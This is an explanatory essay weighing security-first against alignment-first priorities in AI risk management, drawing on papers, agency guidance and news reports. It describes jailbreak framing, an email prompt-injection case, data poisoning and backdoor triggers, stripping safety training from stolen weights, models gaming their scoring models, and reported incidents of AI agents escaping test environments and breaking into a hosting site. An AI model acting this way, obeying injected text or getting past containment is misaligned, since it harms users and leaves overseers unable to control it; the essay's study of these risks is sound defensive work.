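# Security First or Alignment First: Worst-Case Robustness and Average-Case Behaviour as Priorities in AI Risk Management

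## Average-case behaviour and worst-case security

AI risk management means identifying the harm an AI system could do and making that harm rarer or smaller. An AI system can go wrong in ordinary use, such as when a medical chatbot gives a wrong dose or a coding assistant deletes the wrong folder. It can also go wrong because somebody looked for a way to break it and found one. Measures that prevent accidents often do little against attackers, and vice versa. Developers (who train or modify a model) and deployers (who put it to use in a product or an organisation) have limited money and time to address either kind of failure, and people disagree about which should come first.

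*Average-case alignment* is how reliably a model behaves as intended on the inputs it normally receives. *Worst-case security* is what a system still guarantees when an adversary searches for an input or attack route that makes it fail. The adversary is usually an outside attacker, though some researchers also worry that it could be the model itself.

### How a model learns to behave

A chatbot runs on a large language model. To train the model, the developer first feeds it a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) until it predicts the next fragment of a text well. The model can then do many things, including some the developer does not want. So people write ideal answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Other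 people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a separate scoring model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot's model until its answers score well. This step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this sequence of training steps as typical. Some developers replace part of the human feedback with judgements from another AI model, which applies a written list of principles.

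This training gives the model a strong tendency to answer in the way people preferred. It does not determine what the model will do with a request unlike any in the training examples, and attackers use such requests.

### Attacks, and designs that assume them

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if the model refuses to explain how to make a poison, the user might ask instead for a scene in a novel where a chemist talks an apprentice through the steps.

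With *prompt injection* the attacker is normally a third party, and the user is often the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Say a stranger's email contains a line telling any AI assistant to forward the inbox to an outside address. The owner asks the assistant for a summary of the day's mail, and the assistant forwards everything. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. (They call this form "indirect" prompt injection, and use the bare term more widely, to cover attacks that users type in themselves.)

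An attacker can also tamper with a model before it is deployed. *Data poisoning* means planting examples in training data to change what the model learns. For instance, some datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace the pages before the next developer downloads them. A *backdoor* is harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests but comply when a request contains a certain phrase. An attacker can introduce a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by publishing a ready-made model that contains one.

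Published models matter because few organisations build everything themselves. The *AI supply chain* is everything a deployed model depends on: data, base weights (the parameters of the general model that a developer starts from), fine-tuning, code libraries, hosting, tools and plug-ins. A hospital's appointment chatbot might use weights from one company, fine-tuning by a contractor, a code library maintained by volunteers and a calendar plug-in from another supplier. *Provenance* is a verifiable record of where a model or dataset came from and who changed it. With such a record, the hospital can at least check that the weights on its server are the ones the company released.

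Attacks of these kinds still succeed often enough that Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output when malicious people can reach it. A system is *robust-by-design*, a descriptive term rather than the name of a school of thought, if its structure prevents or limits specified harms whatever the model outputs. For example, an email assistant that can read messages but has no means of sending them cannot forward the inbox to a stranger, whatever the stranger writes. It could still give its owner a false summary, because the guarantee covers only the harm the designer had in mind. Much of this protection comes from two ordinary security practices. *Least privilege* gives a system only the access its current task needs, and *containment* sets limits outside the model on what it can reach, for example by running it on an isolated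 machine without internet access.

### Two objectives

The difference between preventing accidents and withstanding attacks is easiest to see in symbols. A developer who wants good average-case behaviour tries to solve

```
min over θ of  E ( L(θ, x) ),   with x drawn from D
```

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, and *x* is one input, made up of a request and anything else the model reads with it. *D* is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind occurs in ordinary use. *L*(θ, *x*) is the loss, which measures how bad the model's response to *x* is and equals zero when the response does exactly what it should. *E* is the expected value, here the average loss over inputs from *D*, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. "Min over θ" means that the developer looks for the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

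A developer who wants worst-case security faces a different problem:

```
min over θ of  max L(θ, x),   over all x in A
```

*A* is the set of inputs an attacker can give the model, and "max" selects the most damaging one. Mathematicians call this the minimax form because the developer minimises a maximum. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast in words. It classes current alignment training as average-case because a company collects a large set of forbidden requests and trains the model to be less likely to answer them, which lowers the expected loss over a fixed sample of what users might ask.

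The minimax form does not include *D*, so an input that nobody would type by accident counts as much as the most common question, provided that an attacker can send it. A tester who draws inputs at random from ordinary traffic gets a fair estimate of the average loss, and the estimate improves with more draws. But these draws give only a lower bound on the maximum loss, because the tester may never have drawn the worst input.

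A deployer can also lower the maximum without retraining the model, either by shrinking *A*, say by keeping strangers' emails away from the model, or by capping *L*, say by removing the assistant's power to move money. Robust-by-design systems rely on these two methods. Changing θ is harder. The classic method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Qi and colleagues note that it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so improving the result of the second formula can worsen that of the first.

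### One failure in a million

Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day, and one ordinary request in a million triggers a particular failure. The failure then occurs by accident about 10 times a day. If an attacker learns which inputs cause it and sends 1,000 of them, those requests make up only about one ten-thousandth of the day's traffic, but every one causes the failure. Daily failures rise from about 10 to about 1,010, and the failure rate over all requests rises about a hundredfold, from one in a million to roughly one in 9,900. Qi and colleagues use the same one-in-a-million odds to explain why past failure rates are a poor guide to security, since an attacker who controls the conditions that trigger a failure can cause it every time.

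If better average-case training halves the accidental failure rate, accidents fall from 10 a day to 5, but the attacker replaces the inputs that no longer work with others that do and still gets 1,000 failures. The developer also might not have known about the problem beforehand, because a test on 100,000 randomly chosen ordinary requests has less than a one in ten chance of triggering the failure even once.

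The example favours the attacker by assuming that they already know the route, which may have taken weeks to find, and that some working inputs survive the retraining. It also treats all failures as equally harmful. That is about right for diverted payments, because a thousand cost roughly a thousand times as much as one. But it is wrong for a dangerous recipe, where one successful request does the damage and hardly changes the failure rate. Ordinary errors can also far outnumber the failures an attacker causes. A model that gets one ordinary request in a hundred wrong fails 100,000 times a day without any attacker.

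### Safety and security as separate disciplines

Engineers distinguished accidents from attacks long before anyone applied either idea to AI. Aviation, chemistry, power grids and nuclear energy each have a safety tradition for accidents and a security tradition for attacks. Qi and colleagues recount that nuclear negotiators dealt with the two separately, and that American officials found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, which might have revealed weaknesses in American installations. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both, so the negotiators had to specify which they meant. Funding for AI research was divided in the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded under a separate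 programme. Qi and colleagues compare the two traditions on four points.

Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from outsiders. This difference helps explain a dispute about jailbreaks in which the two sides address different concerns. Critics point out that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the explanation is usually too naive to be of practical use, so the attack is no great safety hazard. From a security point of view, the attack still matters because it broke a property of the system, its refusal, and the same weakness may matter much more in a more capable model.

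The traditions also assume different causes of failure. People in safety mostly study unintended failures, such as those caused by a badly specified goal or conditions that the training data did not cover, while people in security assume an opponent. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If the danger is noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to detect changes. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so to guard against her Alice needs an authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The distinction between accident and attack is not always clear, though. Qi and colleagues mention users who feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened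 with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

The two formulas reflect different ways of modelling risk. Once engineers have identified a type of accident, its frequency is fairly stable, so past data gives usable probabilities except for extremely rare events. Attackers change their methods in response to the defence, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks. Judgements about security are therefore close to all-or-nothing, and one successful *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence, can be enough to discredit it. This standard can lead people to reject defences that are useful in other ways. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Hendrycks and Dietterich that a defence attackers could bypass still made image classifiers noticeably more robust to common kinds of image corruption.

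The last of the four points is governance, where a rule written for safety may leave security uncovered, or the reverse. In aviation, safety rules cover equipment standards and operating procedures, while security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors, and different experts handle each. US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks when the Food and Drug Administration issued separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress followed with legislation in 2022. Liability may also differ. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if it released a model with no guardrails and harm followed. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through the guardrails anyway, the attack might break the legal link between the company and the harm.

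### Where the distinctions come apart

The distinction between safety and security overlaps a good deal with the distinction between average-case and worst-case work, but the two are not the same.

Much of what security teams do is average-case work. A bank does not expect to stop every fraud, and it judges its controls largely by what fraud costs over a year. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that an economic approach to cybersecurity has kept expected losses from everyday attacks manageable, but that the field has no culture of modelling catastrophic or systemic risks and markets price such risks badly. The essay cites Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. So a developer could give the whole budget to a competent security department and still have no worst-case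 guarantee.

Some alignment research also aims at the worst case, including a model that itself tries to evade its overseers. Lin and colleagues trace the phrase "AI safety" to worries in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, when the aim was already to prevent catastrophe. They would prefer to sort the fields by intent, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate attack under security. That is a workable way to divide research, but it doesn't separate worst-case problems from the rest, because a malfunction can be catastrophic without an attacker and many attacks are routine.

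Priority is better discussed as a choice between two objectives, average-case behaviour and worst-case security, than between departments, although the public argument tends to be between communities. Booth's TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (2026) reported a clash over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered what they called a middle ground between the two camps, after a summer when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their developers' control.

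Developers and deployers who lack the money and time to pursue both objectives have to decide which comes first. Supporters of a *security-first order* would establish worst-case security for the model and its supply chain before working on average-case alignment. Supporters of an *alignment-first order* would first get the model to behave as intended. Others reject any fixed order and would choose according to the system and the harm in question, which fits the conclusion of Qi and colleagues that risk management needs both security and alignment.

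## The case for putting security first

Tallam (2025), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SentinelAI, states the security-first order most plainly. *Security-First AI* calls security a "foundational prerequisite" for AI systems, where security means protecting data, models and the software around them from manipulation and unauthorised access. Tallam argues that an organisation should harden all of these before deployment, then add measures that keep the system to its intended goals, and go on reassessing both. The paper's main example is a system closely aligned with human values that an attacker can still manipulate with crafted inputs. The paper states a position and surveys attacks and defences, but it reports no experiment.

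Lai and Spring, officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had reached a similar view by reasoning from ordinary software. In August 2023, their *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* argued that AI is a type of software, so its makers must build in security from the first idea to the end of the product's life. It called such practices "a foundation on which other guardrails and safety principles depend". Most of its recommendations are routine. Software that opens a model file should guard against code hidden inside it, and flaws in AI products should get public identification numbers, as other software flaws do.

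Lai and Spring also argue that weaknesses peculiar to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker will otherwise take the easier route. For example, someone who wants to hide an object from a security camera's software could craft an image that fools the model, but breaking into the computer that runs the software achieves the same thing and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

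That October, CISA (2023) and its partner agencies extended their secure-by-design recommendations to makers of AI models, but the programme relied on persuasion. About 300 firms had signed a voluntary pledge by the time the programme's leaders left the agency, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives had resisted the firmer commitments in the original plan for the pledge.

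The agencies have since taken a stricter line on AI agents, systems that act on their own to carry out tasks. On 1 May 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance with over 100 recommendations, which Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and to treat monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites". Until security practices mature, organisations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

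### Three claims of different strength

"Security first" can mean at least three things:

- The deployment claim: nobody should put a model to use until it meets a set security threshold.
- The budget claim: security has the first call on money and staff, and alignment gets what remains.
- The evidence claim: nobody should believe an alignment result until someone has shown that the model is intact, meaning that no one has tampered with it or its training data.

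A person can hold one of these claims without the others. For example, a company might refuse to release an insecure model and still spend most of its research money on alignment. Tallam appears to hold both the deployment claim and the budget claim, since the paper makes security a condition of high-stakes deployment and offers its ranking as a guide to allocating resources. Lai and Spring rank engineering work but do not ask anyone to hold back a product. The 2026 guidance on agents makes a mild form of the deployment claim, because it restricts the tasks an organisation should give an agent.

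The deployment claim needs a threshold. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of alignment has pushed aside the thresholds engineers already had. In their account, alignment researchers ask whether a system pursues the intended goal, while safety engineers ask what harm it could do to its surroundings even while pursuing that goal. At the strictest of the engineers' standard "safety integrity levels", a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies instead offer assurances that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of catastrophe would count against release. Khlaaf and Myers West want thresholds for each particular use, set by democratic deliberation rather than by the companies. They compare a general test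 of a model to an airworthiness certificate for vehicles in general, which no regulator issues.

This is a good argument for having a threshold but a poor one for putting security ahead of everything else. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves warn that ranking security threats above safety hazards will make national security failures worse, because security and safety failures can set each other off. Integrity levels are also the wrong measure for this purpose. A tester can show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 by running about 30,000 ordinary trials without a failure, but that limit does not apply to inputs an attacker chooses.

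A security threshold therefore has to specify which attackers the security should stop. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes such a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops fairly well-resourced criminals, and Level 5 stops a leading state that badly wants what the company has. Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between Levels 2 and 3.

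### What a thief can undo

Ladish's main concern is theft of a model's weights, and his case gives the first argument for security its clearest form:

1. Alignment training prevents misuse only while the model keeps that training.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the training.
3. So a developer who cannot protect the weights cannot rely on alignment to prevent misuse.

Ladish's group tested the middle premise on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and removed the model's safety fine-tuning for a few hundred dollars. Some developers also planned to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research. Ladish argues that this is safe only if the people in charge are careful, and that a government or gang that steals such a system under competitive pressure is unlikely to be careful with it.

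If the premises hold, they support a stricter claim than the one about deployment. A thief can take a model from the company's servers before it is released, so if the theft would be catastrophic, the threshold has to apply before training finishes.

The argument does not cover everything that alignment achieves, though. A hospital that runs the original model still gets correct doses from it after someone steals a copy. The argument also does not apply to models whose weights anyone can download. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* makes this criticism of the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nearly all of which rely on bad actors not having the weights. The essay estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, protecting a closed model's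 weights delays a given kind of misuse by about a year. That delay may be very valuable, but it is much less than the argument seems to imply.

### The weakest supplier

An attacker can choose where to strike, and this choice yields an argument about the whole AI supply chain:

1. An attacker will look for the easiest way in.
2. A breach at one point often lets the attacker reach others.
3. So the weakest component limits the security of the whole, however good the model is.

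Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which the United States had spent more than $50 billion designing. Chinese attackers broke into less secure companies in the project and used them to reach the others. Attackers need not be sophisticated. In 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chipmaker Nvidia. It got in by tricking people, without using any previously unknown software flaw.

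The number of components matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system depends on 50 components, each with a 99% chance of getting through the year without a breach, and a breach of any one compromises the whole system. If the components fail independently, the chance that all 50 hold is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60.5%. If the model is one of those components, cutting its chance of a breach tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, raises that figure only to 61.1%. Separating the components, so that a breach in one does not spread, would help far more. Ladish thinks this is difficult in an AI company, where developers' laptops, training machines, code repositories and outside software libraries all connect.

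Attackers are also getting faster at finding the weak component. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports on an alert of 30 November 2026 in which CISA explained that AI attack tools exploit the same vulnerabilities as before but let attackers try more routes against more organisations.

These considerations support the budget claim only if the weakest component lies outside the model. If an email assistant obeys any stranger who writes to it, the assistant is the weakest component. The same premises then imply that the money should go towards changing the assistant's behaviour or reducing its access, and only reducing its access is clearly security work.

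### Tests on a tampered model

The evidence claim has an argument to itself, and it is the tightest of the five:

1. People infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaved in tests.
2. The inference holds only if the model in use is the one they tested, and if it has no hidden behaviour that the tests fail to trigger.
3. Someone who tampers with the weights or the training data can break either condition without changing the test results.
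4. So test results do not show that a model is safe until there is separate evidence of its integrity.

Tallam makes the same point about logs and audit trails, which are of little use to auditors if an intruder could have edited them.

Tests that cannot detect tampering can still be strong evidence about a model's ordinary behaviour, but they offer no reassurance about sabotage. Suppose a buyer thinks that a model has an 80% chance of being sound, an 18% chance of misbehaving in ordinary ways and a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. The buyer's tests catch 90% of ordinary misbehaviour and no backdoors, and sound models always pass. If the model passes, the chance of ordinary misbehaviour falls from 18% to about 2.1% by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence). The chance of a backdoor rises slightly, to about 2.4%, because the tests rule out most ordinary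 misbehaviour but no backdoors. Experiments are needed to find out how easily attackers can plant backdoors that survive testing.

Integrity checks have a gap of their own. Even a complete provenance record cannot show that the developer's training produced what the developer intended.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, identifies a related weakness in alignment training. Most alignment methods use a helper model to train or check the main one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is the scoring model, and the main model can earn high scores by exploiting the helper's mistakes, even with no outsider involved. On this view, alignment requires some worst-case robustness first. FAR.AI still preferred to develop alignment methods that tolerate weak helpers, because years of work on making models robust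 had brought only modest progress.

### Limits that work from outside

Security practitioners often start from the fact that nobody can reliably see why a model does what it does. Their argument runs:

1. Nobody can yet verify from the inside that a powerful model will behave as intended.
2. A limit on what the model can reach works whatever the model is disposed to do.
3. So where a failure would be serious, people should rely on such limits before they rely on the model's good behaviour.

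Cheng (2026) writes in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that permission controls "do not depend on the system's internal state". Cheng compares alignment with education, which reduces crime without eliminating it. The more destruction something can cause, the less societies rely on the good character of the person holding it. They rely on conscience and punishment to deal with theft, but require licences for driving and guard nuclear weapons with physical isolation and checks by several people.

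Cheng bases this position on a much stronger claim, that no set of readable rules could capture what makes language models valuable. Cheng's proof is that such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built from hand-written if-then rules, and that expert systems turned out weaker than language models. The proof fails because it covers only the rules people managed to write, but the case for permissions does not depend on it, since it is enough that nobody can do the verification today.

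Sancho (2026), in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, draws the same lesson from incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Sancho, a threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, argues that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks and that the environments failed to contain them. He wants security teams to ask what an agent can reach, what permissions it has and how quickly someone can stop it.

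Sancho's own account raises a problem for premise 2. OpenAI's agent reportedly found and used a previously unknown flaw to get past its boundary. Even if an outside limit doesn't depend on what a model is disposed to do, it depends on what the model is able to do, so a boundary that held last year's model may not hold this year's. A boundary also can't stop harms that pass through a channel the deployer has to leave open, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot.

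With those exceptions, the argument is the best support for the deployment claim. A deployer can check before release that an assistant has no way to move money, even if questions about its goals remain unsettled. The argument supports the budget claim less, because removing a permission may make a product less useful but need not take money from alignment research.

### Known engineering and open science

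The remaining argument is about where money gets results:

1. With a limited budget, it makes sense to start where known methods will work.
2. Security has such methods, while alignment still needs scientific discoveries that may not come.
3. So security should get the money first.

Ladish calls protecting model weights one of the most tractable problems in the field. He contrasts it with alignment, saying of weight security, "I don't think we have to solve any new fundamental problems in science". He cites phones as an example of what is possible. Phone makers have greatly improved security by using separate chips that protect secrets even after an attacker has compromised the rest of the device.

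But Ladish's own estimates make the work sound far from routine. He cites RAND's suggestion that the research and development for Level 5 could take five years, and he roughly guesses that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that paid this alone would fall behind its competitors, which is why he thinks governments have to be involved. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that a company which dramatically tightens security on its own will also slow its research and its products, for instance by letting fewer employees work with the weights. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that safety research would slow down a lot too, so some alignment work would be lost.

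Premise 2 also mixes two kinds of security. Engineers know a good deal about protecting servers, code and stored files, but much less about making a model withstand hostile inputs. FAR.AI observed in 2023 that ordinary software had become harder to break into, while machine learning systems often remained alarmingly easy to exploit. It subjectively estimated only a 20% chance of solving the problem before AI transforms society. Even permissions, a familiar security tool, are awkward to apply to AI. David Brockler of the security firm NCC Group, a guest in South's *Your AI is not as secure as you think it is*, explains that engineers usually assign permissions to a component once, whereas an AI component becomes more or less trustworthy depending on what it has just read. An assistant that is safe with its owner's calendar open may become unsafe when it opens a stranger's email.

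The argument therefore supports giving budget priority to securing weights, infrastructure and the supply chain, but not to making models attack-resistant before making them aligned, because both are still open research problems.

### Attacks that nobody foresaw

Some people in the security business reject the idea that anyone can build security in from the start. *AI Security will be Bolted On*, a blog post from the security company Root Evidence, lists attack techniques such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) and buffer overflows (writing more data than a program has set aside memory for). The engineers who created the underlying technologies could not have anticipated these attacks, because nobody had yet discovered them. Attackers will likewise find new ways to exploit AI, so some security will always come later. Money spent on theoretical risks is also unavailable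 for dealing with the attacks that actually cause losses.

The history is right, but designers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws without predicting each one. Memory-safe programming languages, for example, largely prevent buffer overflows. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Cable cited estimates that such languages could prevent 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in products written without them. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, though a rise in other flaws would also have lowered that share. However, designers can do this only for classes of flaw that somebody has already identified, and the list of those for AI is still new.

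Least privilege is a better reply, because an assistant that cannot send email will not leak the inbox that way, even under an attack nobody has thought of. Root Evidence recommends something close to this, advising companies to concentrate on the places where AI can act or reach sensitive data and to constrain those places "aggressively". A company can make that design decision on the first day.

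The objection seriously weakens the version of the deployment claim in which a model is fit for use once it has passed a single security test. The agencies behind the 2026 guidance on agents concede that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess security risks fully before deployment, in a passage quoted by ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. American agencies have also begun to plan for failure. Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, from preparation to recovery, which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency set out in October 2026. A defensible threshold has to include the means to detect a breach and withdraw the system, as well as repeated checks as attacks change.

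### Foundations and budgets

The other objection is that although security is necessary, it doesn't follow that it must be funded first. An AI company can secure its servers and work on its model's behaviour at the same time, with different staff. Tallam's comparison of security to a foundation obscures this, because a builder has to lay the foundation before putting up walls.

Suppose a deployment goes well only if the model behaves as intended and nobody breaches it. Let *q* be the probability of intended behaviour and *s* the probability that no breach occurs, and treat the two as independent:

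```
P(deployment goes well) = q × s
```

Both factors are necessary, since the product is zero if either is zero. If *q* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.3, the product is 0.27. Adding 0.1 to *s* raises it to 0.36, while adding 0.1 to *q* raises it only to 0.30. If both improvements take the same resources, improving security is therefore the better use of them. With the values reversed, improving alignment is better by the same margin, although security is just as necessary as before. The priority depends on how weak each factor is now and what resources an improvement would take, neither of which can be inferred from security being a prerequisite.

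The time security takes gives supporters of the budget claim a better reason for urgency. If Level 5 takes five years and dangerous models could arrive sooner, the work has to begin now even if alignment matters more. Lai and Spring add that security becomes more expensive when it is postponed. They call AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, the extra work that engineers store up by taking shortcuts. Both points are good reasons to start security early, but neither justifies delaying alignment, because a company can run the two programmes side by side.

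This objection applies less to the deployment claim and the evidence claim, because neither is about spending. A developer can divide its budget in any way that meets the condition for release. A buyer can also ask for proof of integrity before trusting a test result, regardless of what the developer paid for first.

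## The case for putting behavioural alignment first

A company can protect a model's weights, vet every supplier and still release a model that does the wrong thing when nobody interferes with it. People who favour putting alignment first would therefore start with the model's behaviour and add limits and monitoring as a backup.

Few people say that alignment should come first as plainly as Tallam says that security should. OpenAI comes closest. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, it wrote, "We view model alignment as the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, and described monitoring as an additional layer. In another document that month, it asked for a very high standard of alignment in models with advanced hacking abilities, and called the rapid detection and containment of misaligned actions "a second layer of defense". Both passages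 concern what a model might do of its own accord, and neither ranks alignment above protection against thieves or jailbreakers.

The overview also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier model Sol. This average-case evidence suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol on similar tasks, but it does not establish a limit on how badly Astra could behave.

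A broader case for alignment first has to draw on arguments that people have mostly made for narrower purposes.

### Failures without an attacker

Most people who use an AI system want it to work, so ordinary errors may cause most of the harm. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, a 1% error rate produced 100,000 ordinary mistakes, while the attacker caused 1,000 failures. The attacks do more total harm only if each of those failures is more than 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake.

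Whether everyday mistakes do more harm than attacks depends on the product. A museum chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours wastes a visitor's afternoon, and an attacker who took it over couldn't do much more harm. But if an assistant can read a law firm's files, one theft of those files could do more harm than a year of small mistakes.

The security side can also question the figure of 1,000, since past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Customers complain about ordinary mistakes, so the company has commercial reasons to fix them anyway, whereas nobody complains about a hidden weakness until somebody exploits it.

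The argument from frequency is therefore sound only where the cost of a single failure has a reasonably low ceiling.

### When good average performance is enough

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described such a case precisely. In what he called the low-stakes setting, people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. His reasoning runs as follows:

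1. The developer keeps training the model on the decisions that come up in use, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult ones.
2. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but training on the new data corrects it.
3. Each decision can do only a little damage, so the mistakes in the meantime cost little.
4. The main problem left is to find a good training objective, one that rewards what people actually want.

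Christiano also gave a mathematical version. Let *T* be the number of decisions the system makes and ρ (rho) the most that any one of them can cost. Let *k* be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a model that behaves as intended throughout, to roughly

```
ρ × k × √T
```

To limit the total shortfall, Christiano splits it into one shortfall per decision, valuing each decision as if the system would behave as intended from then on. A standard theorem then limits the sum if the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that small corrections always lead towards the lowest point. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano thought it was reasonable to expect a similar limit for them, but he did not prove it.

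For a case where the condition holds, suppose a company uses a model to forward customers' emails to the right department. A misdirected email costs £2 in staff time, and the company retrains the model after every 100 emails. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives a shortfall of 2 × 100 × 1,000, or £200,000, over a million emails, which is 10% of the £2 million it would cost to misdirect them all. Over 100 million emails, the share falls to 1%. Hostile senders make little difference, because a misdirected email costs £2 whatever the sender's motive.

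The condition fails if the company gives the same model control of a bank account containing £5 million, because one transfer can empty the account and retraining will not recover the money. With ρ at £5 million, the formula allows a shortfall of £500 million over 10,000 transfers even if the company retrains the model after every one, so it offers no protection. The condition also fails if the system can corrupt its own training or seize resources before people can correct it.

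Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used the same division in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They wanted good average performance where no single action is catastrophic, and they wanted to avoid worst-case failures where one could be.

Christiano was choosing which part of the alignment problem to study first, not proposing an order for spending on risk. He started with the objective partly because he expected that a good one would later help make models robust. He did not claim that low-stakes systems are safe. Even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small steps, things could go badly wrong if people didn't understand the steps.

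The bank example also shows how much the argument depends on security. If the company caps transfers at £50 and limits how many the model can make in a day, the stakes become low again and average performance matters most. But the company has to be able to rely on those limits, which are outside the model.

### A model that looks for gaps

A capable model can itself search for a way past its containment, so how much the containment must withstand depends partly on what the model is trying to do. OpenAI notes in discussing Astra that a model with advanced hacking abilities could cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that models that work on a task for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

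The chance that a model crosses a security boundary can depend heavily on how often it tries. Suppose each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the attempts are independent. A model that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If better alignment reduces the attempts to 100, the overall chance falls to about 1%. Improving the boundary so that each attempt is half as likely to succeed would reduce the overall chance only from 63% to about 39%.

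A security engineer can use the same arithmetic to reply. The probability of a breach depends on the number of attempts multiplied by each attempt's chance of success, so a boundary that is 100 times harder to cross is as good as a model that makes 100 times fewer attempts. The boundary also protects what is behind it from outsiders. Testers can attack a boundary directly, but they have no reliable way to check how often a model will try to cross it in situations unlike the tests.

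OpenAI's experience supports this reply. Its tests before deployment missed some failures of the long-running model, which emerged when staff used it internally. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control before restoring limited access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring as well as alignment. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that many workloads were still on hold until they met a stricter security standard, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new environments first. Even alignment research therefore had to wait for secure environments.

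The argument shows that alignment reduces reliance on containment, which matters more as models improve and a fixed boundary becomes easier for them to cross. But it doesn't justify delaying work on that boundary.

### What a security rule has to specify

Security people often speak of protecting a system's intended behaviour, so somebody has to decide what that behaviour is. The mathematics of worst-case security also requires this decision, because the worst input is the one with the highest loss, and nobody can look for it without first deciding which responses count as bad. Christiano made a similar point about formal verification, which means proving that no input can make a system misbehave. He wrote that the proof is difficult and that it is also unclear what people should be trying to prove.

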